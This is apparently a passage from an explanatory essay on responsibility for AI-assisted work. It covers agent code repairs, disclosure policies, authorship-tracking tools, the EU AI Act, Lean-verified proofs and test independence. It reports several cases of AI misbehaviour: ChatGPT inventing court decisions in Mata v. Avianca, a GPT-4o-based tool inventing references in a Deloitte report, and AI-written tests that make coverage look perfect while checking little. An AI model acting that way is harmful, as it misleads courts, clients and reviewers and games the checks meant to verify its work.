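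The groups were small, the review was simulated, and the LLM session always came second, when participants may have been tired. The model was also the reviewer, whereas in the 400-line request it was an author. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the same mutual obligation weakens when a model writes the code, but nobody has tested this directly. If they are right, the colleague loses an author who cares what the colleague thinks of each line, and a rule about ownership can't restore that care.

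### Who repairs an agent's code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined what happens after a team merges a coding agent's work. They compared 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents in popular open-source projects with 5,044 by people. For each one, they looked for a later pull request, merged within 30 days, that fixed that specific change. Human annotators classified a sample of the possible fixes, and a Claude model classified the rest. One of the researchers checked 60 cases that the model had labeled as fixes and found that 54 were correct.

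Over the same period, 3.7% of the agents' merged requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is roughly 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged requests. The study would not have counted slower repairs or errors that nobody noticed.

The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes, while people opened 27.4% and other agents opened 3.0%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human-written requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues take this as evidence that agents largely finish their own work.

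That conclusion holds for writing the fix, but not necessarily for the rest of the job. A person may have noticed the fault, worked out what was wrong and told the agent to fix it, and the fix would still count as the agent's. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a fix to a human-written request counted whether or not the person who made it had written the request. Earlier studies that tracked individuals found that developers fixed only about half of their own defects.

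If a coding agent repaired the importing function overnight, customers would be safe from another double charge, but the company would still owe refunds and might still have nobody who could explain the error. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues raise a related long-term problem. When experienced people leave a project, others who have worked alongside them can take over their code. But nobody works alongside an agent that writes and repairs its own code, and its supplier may discontinue it.

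Project records can also assign responsibility by accident. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not sign its commits, so a project's history usually lists them under the developer's account. Anyone who looks up a faulty line will find a person's name beside it, even if that person never read the line.

### Two failures of review

Two well-known cases outside programming show who answers for an error once it becomes public. In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger sued an airline in federal court in New York over an injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document that cited them.

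According to Judge Kevin Castel's June 2023 order, LoDuca had looked for grammatical errors and checked that the document flowed, but had not read any of the decisions it cited. He did not know that ChatGPT had supplied them, and he trusted Schwartz's research. The airline's lawyers then told the court they could not find most of the cases. When the judge demanded copies, LoDuca and Schwartz filed text that ChatGPT had written.

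Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, for which they were jointly responsible, and made them write to their client and to the real judges named on the invented decisions. He saw nothing wrong in principle with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also indicated he would have seen the matter differently if the two lawyers had admitted the problem when the airline's lawyers first raised it.

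LoDuca was responsible under the rule that whoever submits the work answers for its errors, even though he did not know where the errors came from. The penalty did not cover the time the airline's lawyers had spent searching for cases that did not exist. They had not asked for their costs, and the judge did not award any.

LoDuca had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, so he was less clearly a moral crumple zone, even though he took blame for research that someone else had done with a chatbot. He could have exposed the problem by looking up a single case, no matter who had found the citation.

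In the second case, the source of the errors remained unclear. In 2025, Australia's employment department published a report on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor he knew of. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment.

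A corrected version published that October removed these errors and disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee but did not say publicly whether the AI had caused the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Rudge, an outside reader, recognised false references that both Deloitte's checks and the department's had missed. Neither side paid Rudge for this reviewing. Deloitte refunded part of its fee without anyone having to prove that a model had invented the references. But readers deciding how far to trust the analysis had good reason to ask what else the tool had contributed, because a mistake confined to the footnotes is much less serious than one that came from handing over the reasoning.

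### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight and on disclosure, but at the end of 2026 only the disclosure rules apply. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many systems for hiring staff, marking exams and assessing credit. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

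These provisions address Elish's complaint more directly than the rule that whoever submits the work answers for it, because they require an organisation to give its overseers some real control. However, they are not yet in force. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July 2026 that extended several deadlines. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

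Article 50 requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty starts on 2 August 2026 for systems that reach the market on or after that day, and on 2 December 2026 for older ones. It does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or leave the meaning of the user's text largely unchanged, so it may not apply to a model that polishes a person's draft.

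A separate part of Article 50 requires organisations to disclose AI involvement when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This duty already applies. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the extra time for marking older systems' output does not extend to the other transparency duties.

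The exemption turns a version of the submitter-owns-it rule into law, since a publisher that reviews a text and takes responsibility for it need not tell readers about the AI. It has the same weakness, because the article does not say how thorough the review must be. A consulting firm that published a report like Deloitte's in the EU today could argue that it had reviewed the text and accepted editorial responsibility, even though the review had missed the invented references. A check of grammar and flow like LoDuca's might or might not count. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on Article 50, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but courts may have to decide how much review is enough.

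Neither exception would apply to the 200 customers' case. The importing function is not a text that informs the public, and software that processes ordinary card payments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Their claim would rest on contract and consumer law, which requires them to show only that the company charged them twice.

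## Do disclosure rules and authorship records solve the problem?

After the double charge, the company might decide that it never wants to guess where an error came from again. It could require developers to disclose their use of AI, or install software that records it while they work. From least to most detailed, the main methods are:

- A general statement. The developer writes "I used AI for parts of this change" in the description of the pull request. A scientist might put a similar sentence in a paper's acknowledgements.
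- A commit trailer. The developer or the agent adds a line in a fixed format, such as "Assisted-by: Claude Code", to the end of the message that describes a commit.
- A label on a passage. A comment above a function, or a coloured mark in the editor, tells readers that a model wrote the lines below.
- An authoring-time record. Software logs each edit as it happens, including whether a person or a model made it.

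### How an authoring-time record works

*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that keeps such a record for three coding agents. The tool works with Git, the most widely used version control program. It saves a hidden snapshot of the files just before an agent edits them and another as soon as the agent finishes. It attributes any difference between the two snapshots to the agent, and any changes made between agent edits to the developer.

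Tracybot also saves the conversation behind each edit. Developers often agree on a plan with the agent over several messages and then type something like "go with the first option", which means little by itself. So for Claude Code and Codex, the tool stores the instruction that led to the code change, along with up to five earlier ones that did not change the code. When the developer commits the code, Tracybot attaches a Git note, a short text that Git stores separately from the commit. A colleague can then click on a line and read the discussion that produced it.

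Git AI, a similar tool that is now part of OpenAI, links each line to the agent session and action that generated it. Companies are also trying to agree on a common format. One proposal, Cursor's *Agent Trace*, sorts contributions into human, AI, mixed and unknown. An example in its repository attributes lines 42 to 67 of a file to a particular Claude model and links to the conversation. Supporters in January 2026 included Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules, according to Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026).

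### One generated line, from first draft to merged program

Suppose the agent's first draft of the import function includes a line that converts the amount in a shop's file into cents. The developer renames a variable in that line, then copies it into a second file, which handles refunds. After the colleague approves the pull request, the team combines its five commits into a single new one, which is called squashing, and merges the result.

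A general statement or a trailer is still true after the developer renames the variable, because neither mentions the line. A comment saying that a model wrote the line also stays in place, and would even if the developer replaced the whole line. Tracybot compares the old and new versions of the changed block using BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words they share. If the score is above 0.75, Tracybot still attributes the block to the agent.

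This rule can give different answers for the same edit. Suppose the developer changes one word in the middle of a ten-word block with no repeated words. Nine of the ten single words still match, along with seven of the nine pairs, five of the eight triples and three of the seven runs of four. The standard BLEU formula multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root:

(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

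The block would now count as the developer's. If the developer changed one word in the middle of a 40-word block, the score would be about 0.93 and the agent would keep the credit. The score also ignores what the edit does, even though changing a single symbol can reverse the meaning of a line. Albu and colleagues showed 24 people five examples of the tool's decisions. In four of the five, more than 83% agreed with the tool. But participants found a choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for code that both had worked on.

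Copying is harder to trace. The developer pasted the line into the refunds file, so Tracybot would probably attribute the copy to the developer. Agent Trace can store a fingerprint computed from a passage's text, which could help a tool recognise an exact copy elsewhere. The fingerprint in its example covers 26 lines, so it would not match a single line copied from them.

Git identifies each commit by a code computed from its contents, so squashing creates a commit with a new code, and notes attached to the old commits do not apply to it. Rebasing, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the program, has the same effect. Projects usually merge agents' work in one of these two ways. In the data behind *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), projects had squashed or rebased 2,575 of the 2,794 merged pull requests, or 92%.

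Whoever squashes the commits may leave the trailer out of the new message. If they keep it, the trailer covers all 400 lines, including the 40 that the developer rewrote. Git AI rebuilds its record by combining the logs of the old commits. Tracybot does something similar when a developer amends or rebases a commit. It does this with small programs on the developer's computer, which would not run if someone squashed the commits with a button on the hosting website.

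| Method | What it still tells a reader about the original line | What it tells a reader about the copy |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | AI helped somewhere in the request | The same |
| Commit trailer | If someone kept it, a named tool helped somewhere in the request | The same |
| Comment above the line | A model wrote the line, with no mention of the developer's change | Nothing, unless the developer copied the comment too |
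| Authoring-time record | Which agent first wrote the line and why, if the record survived the squash | Probably that the developer wrote it |

If someone later pastes the line into a different project, only the comment could be copied with it. Tracybot also covers only the agents it is connected to, so if the developer had pasted the line from a chatbot in a web browser, it would have been recorded as the developer's from the start.

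### What projects ask contributors to disclose

Most projects that require disclosure ask for much less detail than this. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular code repositories on GitHub for AI policies and added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies they collected, 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI in code contributions. Disclosure was required by 48.8% and called unnecessary by 4.6%, while 46.6% gave no guidance on it. A smaller study by Hora and Robbes (2026), *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, had found that 51% of 118 policies required disclosure.

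These percentages are shares of the policies found, and most projects have no policy. The search found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, so at most 7% of the 2,000 required disclosure.

Disclosure rules rarely require contributors to identify which parts came from AI. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements about what a disclosure should contain. Of these, 56 were for a description of how the contributor had used AI, 40 for the name of the tool, and 16 for the extent of its use. Only one was for identifying the generated code.

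Many projects ask for disclosure only when AI use is "significant" or "substantial", and leave contributors to decide what that means. The Godot game engine project is more precise and presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial. But a small change can do a lot of harm, and the check missing from the importing function might have been three lines long.

Someone who contributes to several projects can also face contradictory instructions. RustPython, a version of the Python language, requires an "Assisted-by" trailer and forbids "Co-authored-by", which coding agents commonly add. The data-streaming project Apache Kafka accepts "Co-authored-by". Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove any trailer that names an LLM as co-author and "take full ownership of every line". The Linux kernel recently stopped asking for model names, to avoid giving software companies free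 advertising.

Some projects do not ask contributors to disclose AI use because they assume everyone uses it. The database project ClickHouse compares AI to an editor or a keyboard in its policy. The policy of Goose, a coding agent, says to contributors that "it would be odd if you had not" used AI. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 67 open-source projects and identified a group it calls quality-first, whose members apply their existing standards for good, reviewable work instead of writing special rules for AI.

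### Instructions to leave the AI out

Projects also give coding agents instructions in files called AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which the agents read before they start work. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found at least one of these files in 26.3% of them. Among files with rules about commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting the AI in those messages and 3.5% required it. Rules about pull-request descriptions more often required disclosure (5.7%) than prohibited it (1.9%).

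The two kinds of rule mostly came from different projects, so little of the pattern can be explained by projects reasonably wanting disclosure in the description, where reviewers will read it, and not in the permanent history. The files seldom help explain it either, since 74% of their instructions come without a reason. The percentages are approximate, because a language model classified the rules and Zarzycki, who checked a small sample by hand, often disagreed with the models about an instruction's subject.

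The census matters to anyone who uses trailers to measure AI use. Some agents add a trailer by default and others do not, and an agent that normally adds one will omit it if it follows a project's instructions to do so. A missing trailer may therefore reflect a project's rule rather than an attempt to hide anything.

### Why low disclosure rates are not rates of concealment

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, searched pull requests from January to September 2026 for statements that contributors had used AI. They covered 11 quantum computing software projects and eight other scientific projects in Python. Contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43% of pull requests in the median quantum project and 4.56% in the median project of the other group.

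AI use among people in the field is far more common than that. In a survey by Li and colleagues, 715 of 917 respondents said they used AI tools for quantum tasks, though those tasks included reading papers and learning concepts. Many respondents may also never have sent code to any of the 11 projects.

To calculate a rate of concealment, we would need to know how many pull requests contained AI work that the contributor should have disclosed. Suppose a project receives 1,000 requests and contributors disclose AI use in 46 of them, roughly the 4.56% rate. If AI helped with 60 of the 1,000, contributors disclosed it in 77% of those cases, but if it helped with 600, they disclosed it in fewer than 8%.

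Disclosure also depends on whether the project asks about AI use. All eight of the other scientific projects have a pull request template that asks about AI, compared with three of the 11 quantum projects. This may explain part of the tenfold difference between the groups, although disclosure varied more within each group than between them. One enthusiastic contributor can also change a project's disclosure rate. In one project, half of all commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

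The rate was higher among the requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop. Raskin and colleagues found that 13.9% of submitters had disclosed AI use from the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Some of the other 84.5% may have written poor code without AI, and some projects may not have required disclosure, so the figures don't show how many submitters hid their AI use.

Maintainers also chose which requests went into this sample. They may have been more likely to label a request as slop if the submitter admitted using AI, which would raise the disclosure rate, or more patient with submitters who were open about it, which would lower the rate. In addition, two projects supplied about 42% of the sample. Still, the figure shows that maintainers who rely on submitters to identify unwanted AI work will often receive no disclosure.

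### Disclosure in scientific papers

Scientific papers allow a rough comparison between disclosure and use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Yet only 76 (0.1%) of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

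Estimates of actual use are far higher. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) conservatively estimates that at least 10% of papers published in 2024 involved an LLM, based partly on words that models overuse. If that share applied to He and Bu's papers, about 7,500 would have involved an LLM, and only 1% of those would have disclosed it. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the two sets of papers come from different years and fields, and some journals may not require authors to disclose help with language. Use has probably grown since. By August 2026, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* had reported the finding stated in its title.

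Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found statements about AI use in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let them answer on a submission checklist. Authors may be more likely to disclose when asked specifically about AI, though computer scientists may also be more open about it.

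In May 2026, 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure rules. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose policy many of these conferences use, allows authors to generate content with AI but requires them to disclose it fully. None of the four major societies' policies specified what details a disclosure should include.

Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 researchers, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated artificial data, developed a theory or proposed a hypothesis, and among the least necessary when it had edited a paper for readability. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned artificial data, so readers mostly learn about a use that the researchers thought had little need of disclosure. This does not prove that authors hid the more important uses, because they may use AI for editing much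 more often.

The statements can also be formulaic. One statement of about 155 words appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authorship did not account for the repetition. Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. All 95 groups may have used AI only to polish their language, as they stated, but a reader cannot tell whether they described their own work or pasted in text that sounded acceptable.

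Even a brief disclosure can protect an honest author if a detector later flags the paper as AI-generated, because the author can point out that they reported using AI before anyone accused them. The disclosure doesn't prove how much the AI did, but it makes it less likely that the author meant to deceive.

### What a detailed record could do

After the double charge, an authorship record could have shown whether the model left out the check for repeated payments or the developer deleted it. Labels on the finished code cannot show this, because they only mark code that is still there. Tracybot's snapshots would show whether the model's draft included the check. If it did, the company could look into why the developer removed it. If it did not, the saved conversation would show whether the developer had mentioned that a shop might upload the same file twice.

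Investigators may need the original record of an AI session rather than a summary of it. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a scientific software team that linked each change to a log of the session that produced it. When AI wrote readable summaries of these logs, the summaries shortened or obscured the account of how the agent had made its decisions. The team responded by instructing the agent to preserve critical decisions, so the quality of the record still depended partly on the agent.

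Records also make it possible to study quality across many changes. Google could compare warnings in AI and human code only because its tools had logged the origin of every byte. Trailers give a much weaker measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an attempt to measure agents' contribution that found trailers on 14.5% of authorship. A follow-up could not estimate how much more the agents had written, so 14.5% is only a minimum.

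Records are less certain to help reviewers decide where to look, and developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* disagreed about whether they would. One thought a history of the AI's edits would show "which sections to look at more". Another expected such a history to be hard to follow, and did not care where code came from if it worked and looked good. Google's warning rates for AI and human code were also similar enough that knowing the source would not save a reviewer much time. A record would still help the colleague reviewing the 400-line request by showing that one agent had written both the function and its tests.

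None of the tools' developers has yet shown that the tools help reviewers find more errors. The people who evaluated Tracybot saw a demonstration or screenshots and did not use it to review code. Albu and colleagues suggest testing whether the record helps developers understand agents' changes.

### What records and labels cost

Besides authorship, a full record can show every question a developer asked, even the foolish ones, as well as the ideas they rejected and the time of each edit. Tracybot shares snapshots only of committed files, which keeps abandoned experiments private, but it also shares the conversations behind the committed code. Some participants warned that companies could use this information to monitor staff, and others worried about how much storage the records would need in large projects. Albu and colleagues do not set rules for who may read the conversations, leaving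 that to future work.

If managers read these conversations to judge developers, developers may ask the agent fewer questions, or ask a chatbot that keeps no record the company can see. The company's record would then be less complete. A company could reduce this risk by letting only people investigating a failure open the conversations, while still showing everyone else which lines came from an agent.

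Besides causing the loss of trust described earlier, disclosure can hurt honest contributors because of some projects' rules. Mypy, a tool that checks Python code, closes pull requests from new contributors if an LLM mostly generated them with little human input. A newcomer who admits to heavy AI use gives the maintainers a reason to close the request, when keeping quiet might have gotten it reviewed. Kornia, a computer vision library, instead asks contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and promises not to punish anyone for misjudging the blurry line between the last two.

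Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that scientists who disclose using AI for translation may reveal that they are not native English speakers, and so expose themselves to reviewers' bias. They suggest hiding disclosures about language help until the review is over. Authors could then disclose honestly without affecting the review, and reviewers would lose little, because the researchers surveyed rarely thought language editing needed disclosing.

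Labels become less useful as AI use spreads. A reviewer can give extra attention to five labelled requests in 100, but probably doesn't have time to do the same for 95. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that constant labels may tire reviewers, who may then stop noticing them. A more detailed record would remain somewhat useful, since it could still show which agent wrote a passage and what the developer had asked for.

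Labels also work only if readers believe them. In MIT Media Lab's *Same Feedback, Different Source*, 148 people followed a programming tutorial and received feedback on their work. One LLM wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a human teaching assistant. Of those, 46% did not believe the claim, and they spent less time on the task and wrote simpler code than people who had been told truthfully that the feedback came from an AI.

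The comparison has limits, because participants were not randomly assigned to believe or doubt the label, and those who doubted it may have been less motivated anyway. Their doubts were also correct, since the label was false. Reviewers of mixed work are in a harder position, because a statement that a person wrote everything may be true and they usually cannot check. The maintainers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, reject code contributions when they suspect undisclosed AI use. Under such a rule, a contributor who truthfully reports using no AI can still be rejected because their code looks AI-generated.

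A record of who wrote the code doesn't show who checked it. Cursor's specification for Agent Trace explicitly excludes assessing the quality of contributions. Some projects try to record both authorship and review. PicoClaw, an AI assistant, defines "fully AI-generated" as code that a model wrote and the contributor "reviewed and validated", but a contributor can choose that option without having read the code.

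The times in a detailed record could sometimes show that a developer had not read the AI's work. If the agent finished the 280 lines of tests at 4:00 and the developer submitted the request 40 seconds later, the developer had almost certainly not read them. If an hour passed, the record would not show whether the developer had spent it reading the tests.

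## Can work be checked well without knowing who made it?

A reviewer with no record of who wrote what can ask for evidence about the work itself. The colleague reviewing the 400-line pull request would ask the developer to show that the import function charges each customer only once, even when a shop uploads the same file twice.

*AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), an essay on the software engineer Addy Osmani's website, puts this burden on the submitter. It recommends a "PR contract" in which the submitter states what the change is for, proves that it works, rates its risk and names one or two points that need a person's opinion. The contract also asks which parts AI generated, so it still takes some account of origin. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 17.2% of 128 usable answers about contributors' effort favoured the same standards for all code. One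 reviewer said "it does not matter who typed it" if submitters understood a change and had worked on its quality.

### Evidence in place of trust

Which evidence is useful depends on how the work could be wrong. Someone could write a test for the import function from its requirements, without looking at the code. A second researcher could rerun the analysis behind a scientific result and see whether the numbers match, though this wouldn't catch a mistake in the original data. A reviewer could check a citation by opening the source and confirming that it exists and supports the claim.

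A submitter's explanation is also evidence, but a model can write one. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, a vague or generic AI-generated description was the most common reason for postponing a review, chosen by 64.9% of reviewers. A newcomer's professional response to the first comments strongly influenced 82.4% of reviewers, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. But newcomers can also paste those comments into a chatbot, so a live conversation is probably a better test of understanding.

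Limiting the size of changes helps because people accept more wrong changes when code is complex, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request that nobody had time to review. The code was not necessarily bad, according to the essay on Osmani's site.

### A proof that nobody had to trust

Mathematics has the clearest example of checking without trust. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for months. He published it as about 17 million lines of code, without a readable paper (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

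The code is in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking, accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or a model wrote the step.

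Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of the release:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it 16 months earlier, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose the wording.
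- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the one in Mathlib exactly.
- Could it exploit a bug in Lean? Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

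Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker examined 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors. When Sutherland (2026) ran the same checker for *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it took less than 28 minutes. Nobody had to read the proof to establish that it was correct, so its length was not an obstacle.

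On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, offering a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. An expert had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, several people who used AI models to examine it reported problems within about eight hours. Readers could not judge whether the proof was correct from knowing who had written it.

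### What people still have to judge

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement is proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement." Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

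Lean would accept that sentence as a statement but reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to notice. An AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, in Lean. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the system's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

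A correct proof can also establish less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. Torres describes a related problem with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Three researchers showed that its Lean proof did not match the written proof.

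Lean's manual recommends the same strict checking procedure, its strictest, for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for deliberately deceptive ones. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing only the statements to be proved. The submitter returns a file with the proofs, and a program compares the statements in the two files and runs several checkers. Mathematicians who use this procedure for every proof don't need to know which ones AI wrote.

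Checking a proof is also much faster than understanding it. Rubinstein has used AI to help draft a 265-page guide to the argument. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements, but does not yet fully prove any of them in readable form. Mathematicians can rely on the result now, but will have to understand the ideas before they can adapt them to other problems.

### Work without a complete check

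Most mixed work has no equivalent of Lean. Checks can settle some questions about it and leave others to judgement.

| Work | What a check can settle | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement says what they meant |
| Import function | Whether it works in the cases tested | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Literature review | Whether the sources exist and support the claims | Whether it omits important studies or weighs them unfairly |
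| Policy report | Whether someone can reproduce the calculations | Whether the recommendations are wise |
| Design decision | Whether the design meets its targets for speed and cost | Whether those were the right targets |

A reviewer could confirm all 80 references in a literature review without noticing that it left out every trial that found no effect. Finding the missing trials would mean repeating the search, which could take almost as long as the original work. A reviewer can more easily repeat part of the search if authors publish their search terms and their reasons for excluding studies. Otherwise the reader has to trust whoever did the search, and has good reason to ask whether that was a researcher or a model.

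The import function also involves a choice between rejecting a shop's whole file when one line is damaged and importing the rest. Tests can confirm either behavior, but the colleague has to decide which is better for the shops. The developer's reasons would help, and a good reason is no worse if a model suggested it.

### Tests from the same source as the code

A passing test gives the colleague less evidence that the code is correct when one model wrote both the code and the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's import function fails to handle repeated files. Tests written independently by someone working from the requirements might have a 70% chance of catching the omission. Tests by the same model might have only a 20% chance, because the model may omit the same case again.

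If independent tests pass, the chance that the function still has the fault is:

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3%

If the model's own tests pass, the 0.30 becomes 0.80 and the chance is about 8%, barely lower than before anyone ran a test.

Some tests get their expected result by calling the function they are supposed to check, so they pass even when the function is wrong. One reviewer told Rahman and colleagues that AI-generated tests often miss important cases "while making coverage look perfect." Coverage is the share of the code that runs during testing, so it can be high even if the tests don't check that the code's results are right.

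A person who writes both the code and the tests can also make the same mistake in both. The colleague can avoid this problem without knowing who wrote either, by writing one test that imports the same file twice. They can also delete a safety check from a copy of the function and see whether any of the developer's tests fail.

Even tests that people have vetted miss many errors. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

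The team then asked three Claude models to review 90 patches that had passed the original tests. By the team's final labels, 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, but at every setting they accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. The most accurate setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. Its reviews cost an average of 12 cents each.

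These figures may understate the reviewers' accuracy. For 32 of the wrong patches, the original problem description may not have required what the stronger test checked, so accepting them may have been reasonable. Even so, an AI reviewer's approval is not strong enough evidence to replace other checks. Shen and colleagues estimate that if one patch in six is wrong, screening with the best setting would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

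### What reviewers accept when the tests pass

Reviewers seem to want more than passing tests before they accept a change, especially one written by AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026), Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents said how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. They answered once for human-written changes and once for AI-generated ones.

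| Kind of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-generated | Rated the AI version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
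| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |

The gap was largest for reorganised code. Tests can show that the new code gives the right answers in some cases, but not that it behaves like the old code in every case, so reviewers may rely on the author's word and trust a person's more than an AI's. Few would accept a security change from either without an explanation, so the author made less difference there. A team that wants to treat all authors alike could also require explanations for other changes where tests prove little.

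The gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship. The question about human-written changes always came first, which may have encouraged people to contrast the two. The question about AI also emphasized the need for a human explanation more strongly. Rahman and colleagues therefore call the gaps upper bounds. The figures also measure what people said they intended to do rather than their behaviour.

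### Measuring a review with planted errors

A team can measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some in a copy of the work. Suppose an editor adds 20 errors to a long report, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. They found 60% of the planted errors, so if they also found 60% of the real ones:

real errors in total ≈ 30 / (12/20) = 50

About 20 real errors would remain. The editor does not need to know who wrote any part of the report.

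Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. Reviewers who found 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate from 39% to 78%. The report would then contain 38 to 78 real errors, with 8 to 48 still to find.

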